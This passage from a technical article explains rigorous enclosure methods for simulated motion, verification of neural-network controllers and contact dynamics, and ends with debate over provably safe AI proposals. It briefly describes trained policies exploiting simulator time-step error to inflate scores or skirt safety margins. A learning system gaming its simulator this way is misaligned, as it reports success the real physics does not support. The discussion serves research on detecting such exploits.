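How the program writes a formula matters more. If x lies in [0.9, 1.1], computing 0.9x gives [0.81, 0.99], but computing x − 0.1x with separate ranges for the two terms gives [0.9, 1.1] − [0.09, 0.11] = [0.79, 1.01]. The second range is wider because its bounds combine the smallest x with the largest 0.1x, and the largest x with the smallest 0.1x, even though x has the same value in both terms. This is called the dependency problem, and it makes enclosures wider but not wrong.

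### What the whole-step set adds

The set from the first stage covers the instants between samples. Take the robot arm whose tip went 1 mm over its line between two safe samples. The tip never moves faster than 0.2 m/s, so a single 20 ms step encloses it within 4 mm of the line on either side. With four 5 ms steps, the enclosure extends at most 1.25 mm over the line. Both enclosures cross the line, so the program can't certify the arm as safe with either step size.

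The whole-step set also keeps the program from missing a thin wall. If a ball moves at 10 m/s for an 18.2 ms step, the set is 182 mm long. A wall anywhere in that range overlaps the set, so the program has to check for a collision.

The inclusion test limits the step length. For x' = −x, no trial set passes if h is 1 or more. For an undamped vibration of angular frequency ω, the limit for this simple test is 1/ω, half the stability limit of semi-implicit Euler. For a 1 kg body on the hard floor described earlier, steps must be shorter than 1 ms. If a program finds no suitable trial set, it has to shorten the step or report failure.

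### The wrapping effect

A correct enclosure can still grow too wide to be useful. An undamped spring's state moves in a circle on a graph of suitably scaled position and velocity, and a small square of possible states rotates without growing. But a program that stores one range for position and one for velocity has to cover the tilted square with an upright one. After an eighth of a turn, the upright square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the program repeats this every eighth of a turn, the square is 16 times as wide after a full turn.

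Shorter steps make this problem, called the wrapping effect, worse. As the steps shrink, the growth per turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535. For the soft spring introduced at the start, an uncertainty of 1 mm would become half a meter after one swing of 0.63 s.

One remedy is to use shapes that can rotate, such as zonotopes. A zonotope has a center and a list of vectors, and contains every point obtained by multiplying each vector by its own number between −1 and 1 and adding the results to the center. The program can rotate the center and the vectors without enlarging the set. But each step usually adds vectors for new errors, so the program eventually has to merge some of them, which makes the set larger.

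A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the starting values plus a small range that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. For the spring, the polynomial records how the final position depends on the starting position and velocity, so wrapping affects only the small leftover range. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) reports that Taylor models can handle large starting regions over long integrations, and mentions uses in solar-system dynamics and particle beams.

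Curved motion can bend a set into a shape that neither method describes well. The program can then split the set and enclose each part separately. This helps at first, but halving the set along every dimension doubles the number of parts once per dimension, so a system with 12 state variables would have 4,096 parts after one round.

None of these methods removes real sensitivity to the starting state. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* tested its method on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables. After 25 units of time, the enclosure became too wide to use and the computation stopped. An ordinary solver keeps going past such a point but may return the wrong trajectory.

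### Proofs about the Lorenz attractor

The best-known proof by validated integration also concerns the Lorenz equations. Simulations had long suggested that their solutions settle onto a chaotic, butterfly-shaped set. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) gave the first proof of this, without following any solution for a long time.

He chose a horizontal plane that the solutions keep crossing, and covered the relevant part of it with 7,260 small rectangles and their mirror images. For each rectangle, his program enclosed all solutions starting there until they returned to the plane, then checked that they landed in the covered region. If every rectangle passes, the solutions keep returning to the region forever, so the program only has to follow them for one circuit. The program also computed bounds on how quickly neighboring solutions separate, which the proof of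 chaos needs.

Tucker used Euler's method with a proven limit on its error. His program moved each rectangle from one intermediate plane to the next and split any that grew too large. Near the origin, some solutions slow down so much that they never leave, so no number of steps would be enough. Tucker stopped the program at a small cube around the origin and worked out by hand how solutions pass through it. The computation took about 100 hours on 20 workstations.

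A proof of this kind depends on the program being correct, and Tucker found and fixed some bugs in his own. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, therefore wrote a new solver and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a system that checks mathematical proofs. The solver confirmed Tucker's numerical results in 6 hours and 33 minutes on 22 processor cores, using about 132 hours of processor time. Tucker's program uses about 30 hours on a modern computer. The guarantee still depends on the compiler and on Tucker's analysis near the origin, which Immler assumed to be correct.

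An earlier version of Immler's solver needed about 7,000 processor hours to compute a simpler enclosure that left out the separation of neighboring solutions. The new version can compute the same enclosure in about 3 hours, mainly because it splits less and uses fewer intermediate planes.

### Neural networks and held commands

A learned controller adds a second calculation to the loop. At each decision, the program encloses every command the network could give for the current set of states. It then holds that range of commands for one control period T while it encloses the motion, and repeats.

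To enclose a network, the program goes through it layer by layer. A common type of neuron outputs its input z if z is positive, and zero otherwise. If z lies between −1 and 3, the output equals 0.75·z + e, where e lies between 0 and 0.75. The program can therefore replace the neuron with a straight line and a bounded error.

The line matters because it keeps the connection between state and command. Suppose x' = u, the controller sets u = −5x and holds it for T = 0.1 s, and x starts between 0.9 and 1.1. Each decision halves x, so the true range after one period is [0.45, 0.55]. If the program stores only that u lies between −5.5 and −4.5, it gets [0.35, 0.65], which is 1.5 times as wide as the starting range. The enclosure widens by the same factor at every decision. After ten decisions, it is 58 times as wide as the starting range, while the true range is about a thousandth as wide.

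### What the tools can prove

A yearly competition tests reachability tools on systems with neural-network controllers. The latest report, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that the controller met its requirement from every allowed starting state.

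| System | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

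The quadrotor is the largest system that any tool proved meets its requirement. CORA, which uses a curved type of zonotope, took half a minute. CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour because it split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the starting set a hundred times smaller in each uncertain dimension.

Systems with few variables can also be hard to verify. Docking has just four, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and no tool has proved that the spacecraft always obeys it. In another benchmark, a cart has to balance a pole for 10 s with a new command every 20 ms, or 500 decisions in total. CORA proved this only after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent decisions make the enclosures wider.

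Training can make a controller easier to verify. In one benchmark, a robot must drive around an obstacle. CORA took 412 s to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 s to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single states.

The fourth tool, immrax, can't handle held commands and treats the controller as if it responded continuously. This changed the result for a single pendulum, where the other three tools proved that the controller with held commands meets its requirement, but immrax found a run with continuous feedback that violates it. A proof therefore has to include the hold and the value of T that the real machine uses.

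Enclosures can also confirm failures. When CORA finds a violation in an ordinary simulation, it encloses that run before reporting it, because the violation could be a numerical error. CORA used this method to confirm that the controller of a simulated airplane with 12 state variables breaks its limits.

Sasaki and colleagues report that the list of solved cases has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, and none of the 12 systems includes contact.

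### Enclosing an impact

Contact makes the problem harder because the equations change at impact, and the program has only a range of possible impact times. Suppose a ball falls at 1 m/s from a height between 9 and 11 mm. It reaches the floor after 9 to 11 ms. Between those times, the set of possible states is in two pieces, one with the ball still falling and one with it already rising. The program has to collect every state in which the ball could touch the floor, apply the bounce rule to those states, and continue from the result.

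This works well only if every solution hits the floor at a speed clearly above zero. If some of them barely touch it, a tiny difference decides whether an impact happens, and the program has to follow both possibilities. Repeated bounces can also stop the program from advancing. If the first bounce lasts 0.4 s and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many bounces fit into 0.8 s, and a program that handles one impact at a time never gets past the end of that interval.

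The number of possibilities also multiplies. Each foot of a four-legged robot can be off the ground, sticking or sliding, which gives 81 combinations. If all four feet land at nearly the same time, they can land in 24 orders.

With rigid bodies and friction, even an exact starting state may not determine what happens next. *Contact aware Control of Dynamic Manipulation* reports that this can happen when a single block slides into a wall. It uses a differential inclusion, which gives a set of allowed rates of change instead of one, to allow every order in which the contacts might resolve. An enclosure then has to contain all the outcomes. In other cases, no solution with finite forces exists. Beker and colleagues cite a 1990s proof that deciding whether such a solution exists for a set of sliding contacts is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

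Soft contacts avoid these ambiguities because the positions and velocities determine the force. But a stiff contact needs short steps, and the Taylor expansion doesn't hold across the instant when the force switches on, so the program still has to enclose that instant.

### Robots in contact

Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, enclosed the gait of a simplified two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. Like Tucker, they needed only one circuit:

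1. They start with an ellipsoid of states around the normal state just after a footstep.
2. They enclose the motion until every state in the set must have reached the ground.
3. They collect all the states in which the foot could touch down, at any time during that interval.
4. They apply the impact rule and check that the results lie inside the original ellipsoid.

If the check succeeds, the walker stays within the enclosed states at every later step. Madabushi and colleagues also used the method to search for a controller that makes this safe set as large as possible.

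The proof requires the foot to be moving downward at every possible touchdown, so it wouldn't cover a foot that scuffs the ground. It also assumes an exact solution of the equations for the ellipsoid's center, shape and size. If a program solves these equations with an ordinary integrator, it must also bound the integrator's time-step error for the proof to hold.

Older methods handle fewer state variables. Madabushi and colleagues report that one based on polynomials typically handles fewer than ten. Another, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables already require 100 million points. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions*, by Borquez, Peng and colleagues, extended this method to systems that switch between modes, as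 walking robots do. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024) replaced the grid with a neural network for a two-link walker, but acknowledges that the learned sets can't strictly guarantee safety.

The closest link to a real robot comes from a simple collision. *Formal Verification of Robotic Contact Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Tang and Althoff, 2023) extended reachability analysis to contact with commands that change only at discrete times. For their next study, *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024), they pressed a robot arm onto a wooden board and modeled it with five state variables and two modes, contact and no contact. They modeled the contact as a damped spring with a stiffness of about 36,500 N/m.

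An enclosure covers only the solutions of the equations used to compute it, and no arm follows such a simple model exactly. Tang and Althoff therefore added unknown disturbances to the motion, the measurements and the moment of contact. They made these disturbances just large enough for the enclosure to contain every measurement from ten impacts at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The fitted model's enclosure also contained all the measurements from impacts at three speeds in between, which they had not used for fitting.

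At 0.25 m/s, above the arm's normal limit, the measurements left the enclosure because the impact tilted the robot's mounting, and the model didn't include that tilt. The calculation was still correct for the model's equations. After Tang and Althoff added one recording at that speed, the new enclosure contained the other impacts at 0.25 m/s and those at 0.225 m/s. Agreement with past measurements is good evidence for a model, but it can't prove that the next impact will stay inside the enclosure.

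Liu and Althoff keep the problem small by running the analysis while the robot works. Before the robot carries out a command, their program checks that a fail-safe maneuver would keep all possible contact forces with a person within set limits. The program therefore has to enclose only the next short maneuver from the current situation.

### How far this is from a legged robot

A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has 36 state variables: 12 joint positions, 12 joint speeds and 12 for its body. The competition's quadrotor has a third as many and never touches anything. Halving each of the 36 dimensions once would produce about 69 billion parts. At 50 decisions a second, ten seconds of walking would involve as many decisions as the cart-pole task, plus dozens of footsteps. The contact enclosures described above cover one foot or one tool at a time.

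Enclosing a single run is much easier because the starting set can be one exact state. JuliaReach took 14 minutes to prove the double pendulum safe for every state in its starting set, but 0.4 seconds to enclose one unsafe run of the same pendulum with a different controller. It enclosed a failing run of the 12-variable airplane in 2 seconds.

This could be enough to expose some discretization exploits. Suppose a simulated swimmer scores 12.0, and an enclosure of the same run, with the same equations and policy, shows that the exact score lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Unlike a refinement test, this would prove that at least 11.5 points came from numerical error. For a gait with many impacts, the enclosure may become too wide to show whether the score is mostly error, because small differences in when a foot lands can grow at every step.

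## What must a simulated world supply before a continuous-time guarantee holds?

A program can enclose the exact motion of a simulated robot only if that motion exists. Many simulators specify how to get from one time step to the next without defining the motion that the steps approximate.

### A definite motion

The main obstacle is rigid contact with dry friction. From 1895 on, the French mathematician Paul Painlevé published examples in which Coulomb's law allows no motion at all, or more than one. Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, work through a falling rod that slides on its lower end, tip first, like chalk pushed across a blackboard. If the rod has mass m and the ground pushes up on the tip with a force N, the tip accelerates upward at

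b + p·N/m

Here b is the tip's acceleration without contact. Normally p is positive, so if the tip would otherwise sink (b < 0), exactly one force keeps it on the surface. But friction also turns the rod, which can drive the tip downward. For a uniform rod at an angle θ to the ground,

p = 1 + 3cos²θ − 3μ·sin θ·cos θ

With a friction coefficient of μ = 2, a high value proposed for rubber on rubber, p is about −0.8 at 63°, so pushing on the tip makes it sink faster. If b is negative, the equations have no solution, because the tip sinks into the ground with or without a force. If b is +4 m/s² and the rod weighs 1 kg, they have two solutions. The tip can lift off, or a force of 5 N can hold it down.

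A uniform rod needs a friction coefficient above 4/3 for this, but the threshold depends on how the mass is distributed. If all the mass is spread evenly over the middle 40% of the rod, the threshold falls to about 0.47, which many ordinary surfaces exceed. An optimizer that designs bodies as well as controllers could therefore move a robot into the range where the paradox occurs.

Impacts also cause trouble. An endless series of shrinking bounces can stall an enclosure program. Champneys and Várkonyi describe the reverse, in which infinitely many growing bounces start from continuous contact. Because there is no first bounce, the equations don't determine when the bouncing begins.

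Theorists resolve many of these cases by allowing sudden jumps in velocity, and Kurtz and Castro trace the impulses in many robot simulators to this idea. For a single contact point in a plane, Champneys and Várkonyi settle all but exceptional cases by making the contact slightly soft, then letting its stiffness grow without limit. In *Dynamics of mechanical systems with multiple sliding contacts*, Várkonyi (2016) finds that impulses don't always restore a solution when there are several sliding contacts. He counts this as further evidence that rigid-body mechanics with friction can't become a complete and consistent theory.

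### Equations or a rule for each step

Engineering programs such as Adams avoid the paradox with soft contacts and smoothed friction, so shorter steps approximate one fixed motion.

In other simulators, the rule for computing the next state is itself the model. This rule can return an answer even where the rigid-body equations have no solution. But MuJoCo's manual notes that researchers rarely investigate what such rules approach as the time step h shrinks, and that with several simultaneous contacts the result can depend on how one takes the limit. A researcher can still prove that such a program never produces a collision at h = 4 ms, but the proof doesn't cover h = 2 ms or continuous time.

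MuJoCo defines its soft contacts in continuous time, except under the new discrete integrator. Even when the equations are well defined, the numerical method has to converge to the intended ones. If part of the gliding height remains at every step size h, the simulation converges to a world in which sliding bodies hover.

### An error bound for every reachable motion

Convergence guarantees a small error only for a small enough h, so a proof also needs a bound at the h in use. Suppose the computed path's rate of change never differs by more than ε from the rate that the equations give at the same state. Suppose also that the rates at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. The distance d between the computed and exact motions then grows at a rate of at most L·d + ε. If d starts at zero,

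d(t) ≤ (ε/L)·(e^(Lt) − 1)

With L = 5 per second, the bound on the deviation after two seconds is about 4,400 times ε, so an error rate of 0.01 mm/s allows a deviation of up to 44 mm. After three seconds, the factor is about 650,000. Each extra second requires steps about 150 times shorter to keep the same bound with a first-order method, but only 3.5 times shorter with a fourth-order method if the forces are smooth.

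The value of ε must cover every motion the optimizer can reach. Under Euler's method, position error can grow at a rate of up to h times the acceleration. At h = 1 ms, that is 0.02 m/s for a part accelerating at 20 m/s², but 1 m/s for a part that a strong motor accelerates at 1,000 m/s². It is therefore safe to derive ε from enforced limits on speed and torque, but not from measurements of ordinary walking.

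Contact makes L very large. For a 1 kg foot on the hard floor from the earlier examples, L is about 1,000 per second when position and velocity share a suitable scale. If the foot rests there for two seconds, the growth factor e^(Lt) has 869 digits. The true error grows far less, because a spring makes two nearby states circle each other, and L includes the speed of that circling even though it doesn't move the states apart.

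A tighter bound uses the actual rate at which nearby exact motions separate. In a contracting system, they approach each other at some rate c or faster. The deviation d then changes at a rate of at most ε − c·d, so it never exceeds ε/c. With c = 5 per second, the limit is 0.2ε however long the simulation runs, because earlier errors shrink as new ones are added.

A well-damped arm that holds a fixed pose can contract in this way. A walking robot generally doesn't, since a hard enough push makes it fall. Even in a stable gait, two copies of the robot half a stride apart can stay that far apart.

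### What a margin makes provable

*Axiomatization of Compact Initial Value Problems* (Platzer and Qian, 2024) proves that limited numerical accuracy does not, in principle, prevent a continuous-time guarantee for a large class of systems. The theorem covers polynomial differential equations over a finite time, with a bounded set of starting states that includes its boundary. If every motion stays inside a bounded safe region without touching its boundary, a formal proof of this exists, and a procedure can construct it from numerical approximations. This procedure checks the output of any solver, whereas Immler's correctness proof covers one particular solver.

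The condition about the boundary supplies the margin. If the barrier function b stays strictly below zero on all these motions, its highest value is also below zero, which leaves room for the error of a sufficiently accurate approximation. A motion that reaches b = 0 without crossing it is still safe, but approximations alone can't distinguish it from one that crosses slightly. Platzer and Qian show that a complete method for such cases would solve a decision problem that was still open when they wrote.

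The theorem doesn't guarantee a short computation. It also doesn't directly cover a contact force that switches on at touchdown, because no single polynomial describes that force.

### Carrying a proof from steps to continuous time

Computer scientists transfer proofs between discrete and continuous models with an approximate simulation relation, which pairs each state of the continuous system with a nearby state of the discrete one. For every move the continuous system can make, the discrete system must have a matching move that takes nearly the same time and ends in another valid pair, so the match lasts for the whole run. An approximate bisimulation also requires the continuous system to match every move of the discrete one.

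Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP*, use one tolerance for time and another for values. They prove that every state the continuous system can reach lies within the value tolerance of a state the discrete system can reach. If every reachable discrete state is farther than that tolerance from any unsafe state, the continuous system is safe. To construct such a discrete model, they require that the equations' solutions settle to a single resting state and that the system remain safe under small errors. Their case study is a water tank, a much easier case than a legged robot.

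Because of the time tolerance, the proof also depends on the controller's timing. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024) uses the same relation to connect a verified model to the C program that runs on the machine. With a tolerance of 1 ms, a command due at 20 ms may arrive as late as 21 ms. If it arrives at 25 ms, the relation fails and the proof no longer applies, however accurate the integrator is. The model must also include the zero-order hold.

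*HpC* (2025) recommends proving the continuous model safe before discretizing it. Someone who trains a policy in a simulator works in the opposite direction, so whether safety in simulation carries over to continuous time depends on how far the policy stays from unsafe states. Suppose a researcher has proved that a continuous-time model of an arm stays within 4 mm of its simulated path, accounting for late commands and motion between samples. If the simulated tip stays at least 6 mm from a forbidden line, the tip in the continuous model stays at least 2 mm away.

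But if the reward favors a short path, an optimizer will tend to move the tip as close to the line as the simulator allows. At 3 mm from the line, the simulated run is still safe, but the proof no longer rules out a crossing. The researcher can move the line 5 mm inward during training, so that even a policy that follows the new line exactly leaves room for the error. The 4 mm bound must also hold for the new policy. If the policy learns to move faster than the proof assumed, both the bound and the margin have to grow.

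### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The paper ranks types of world model by how much safety each could provide, with trained black-box simulators near the bottom and models proved to be "sound abstractions" of physical laws near the top.

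A sound abstraction must include every next state that can really occur. An ordinary simulator doesn't do this at any step size h, because it returns a single next state that differs slightly from the exact one. Including every state within a proven error bound of the computed state fixes this, at least relative to the simulator's equations. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for such conservative models where they are feasible, but don't discuss time-stepping.

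A simple formula can account for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most q per step, a policy proved safe in it for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and q = 0.1%, that is 37%. The formula suits rare surprises better than time-step error, which affects nearly every step. It works for a simulator only if "wrong" means outside a stated error bound and q holds for the policy the optimizer finds, rather than for typical behavior.

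Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that chaos makes accurate models impossible by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must operate in a world predictable enough to model. The second argument is weaker for robots, because a robot can use feedback to correct its course even if it can't predict the effect of each footfall.

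Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a program based on these ideas. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), sought early applications "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". It listed as an open question whether a proof system could use approximations with certified error bounds, including those from discretized equations. The revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), still aims for a common language for discrete and continuous models, but it now puts cybersecurity first and leaves control of physical systems until the tools mature.

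Other recent work also treats the world model as an unsolved problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes models with formal guarantees as still hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose error they can measure. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) argues that a model that is certified over a modest range and reliably rejects queries outside it is more useful for control than one with better average accuracy. A physics engine built on this principle would stop, or mark the run as unproved, when a policy produced speeds or forces beyond those assumed by the engine's error bound.

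### The critics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that such proofs will at best cover rough approximations of physical behavior over short periods, and that nobody can measure the starting state well enough. The growth bound supports both points for systems that don't contract. At L = 5 per second, an initial error of 1 mm can grow to 22 m in two seconds, even with a perfect integrator.

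One commenter objects that the essay attacks an exaggerated version of the proposals, which include much narrower goals. Steve Omohundro, a coauthor of the 2024 proposal, replies in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems so that proofs are possible. For a robot, that could mean soft feet, enforced speed limits and well-damped joints, which would lower ε or make the motion contract. Another commenter answers that the approximations engineers use are local and often rest on measurements instead of derivations from physics. For example, engineers measure the coefficient of friction for each pair of surfaces.

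The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker also warns that proofs about neural networks become irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Enclosures can account for rounding, but not for a physical effect that the model omits. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, finds that checks on code and its execution overstate physical correctness.

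None of these critics analyzes contact in detail, but contact strengthens their case. With several rigid, sliding contacts, there may be no unique motion to bound. Soft contacts make the motion unique again, but L becomes huge and touchdown times are uncertain. AI that finds proofs faster, which ARIA's program relies on, doesn't remove either problem. For now, long runs with many contacts can't be usefully bounded, although Tang and Althoff's work with a robot arm and a wooden board shows that a single, simple contact can be.

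A real robot can often manage with guarantees that cover much shorter periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead a proof must cover and keeping a backup controller ready. If the robot measures its state every 0.1 s and L = 5 per second, the error bound multiplies ε by only 0.13 before the next measurement, compared with 4,400 over two seconds. Each measurement has its own error, but it resets the integration error to zero, which never happens in a purely simulated run.
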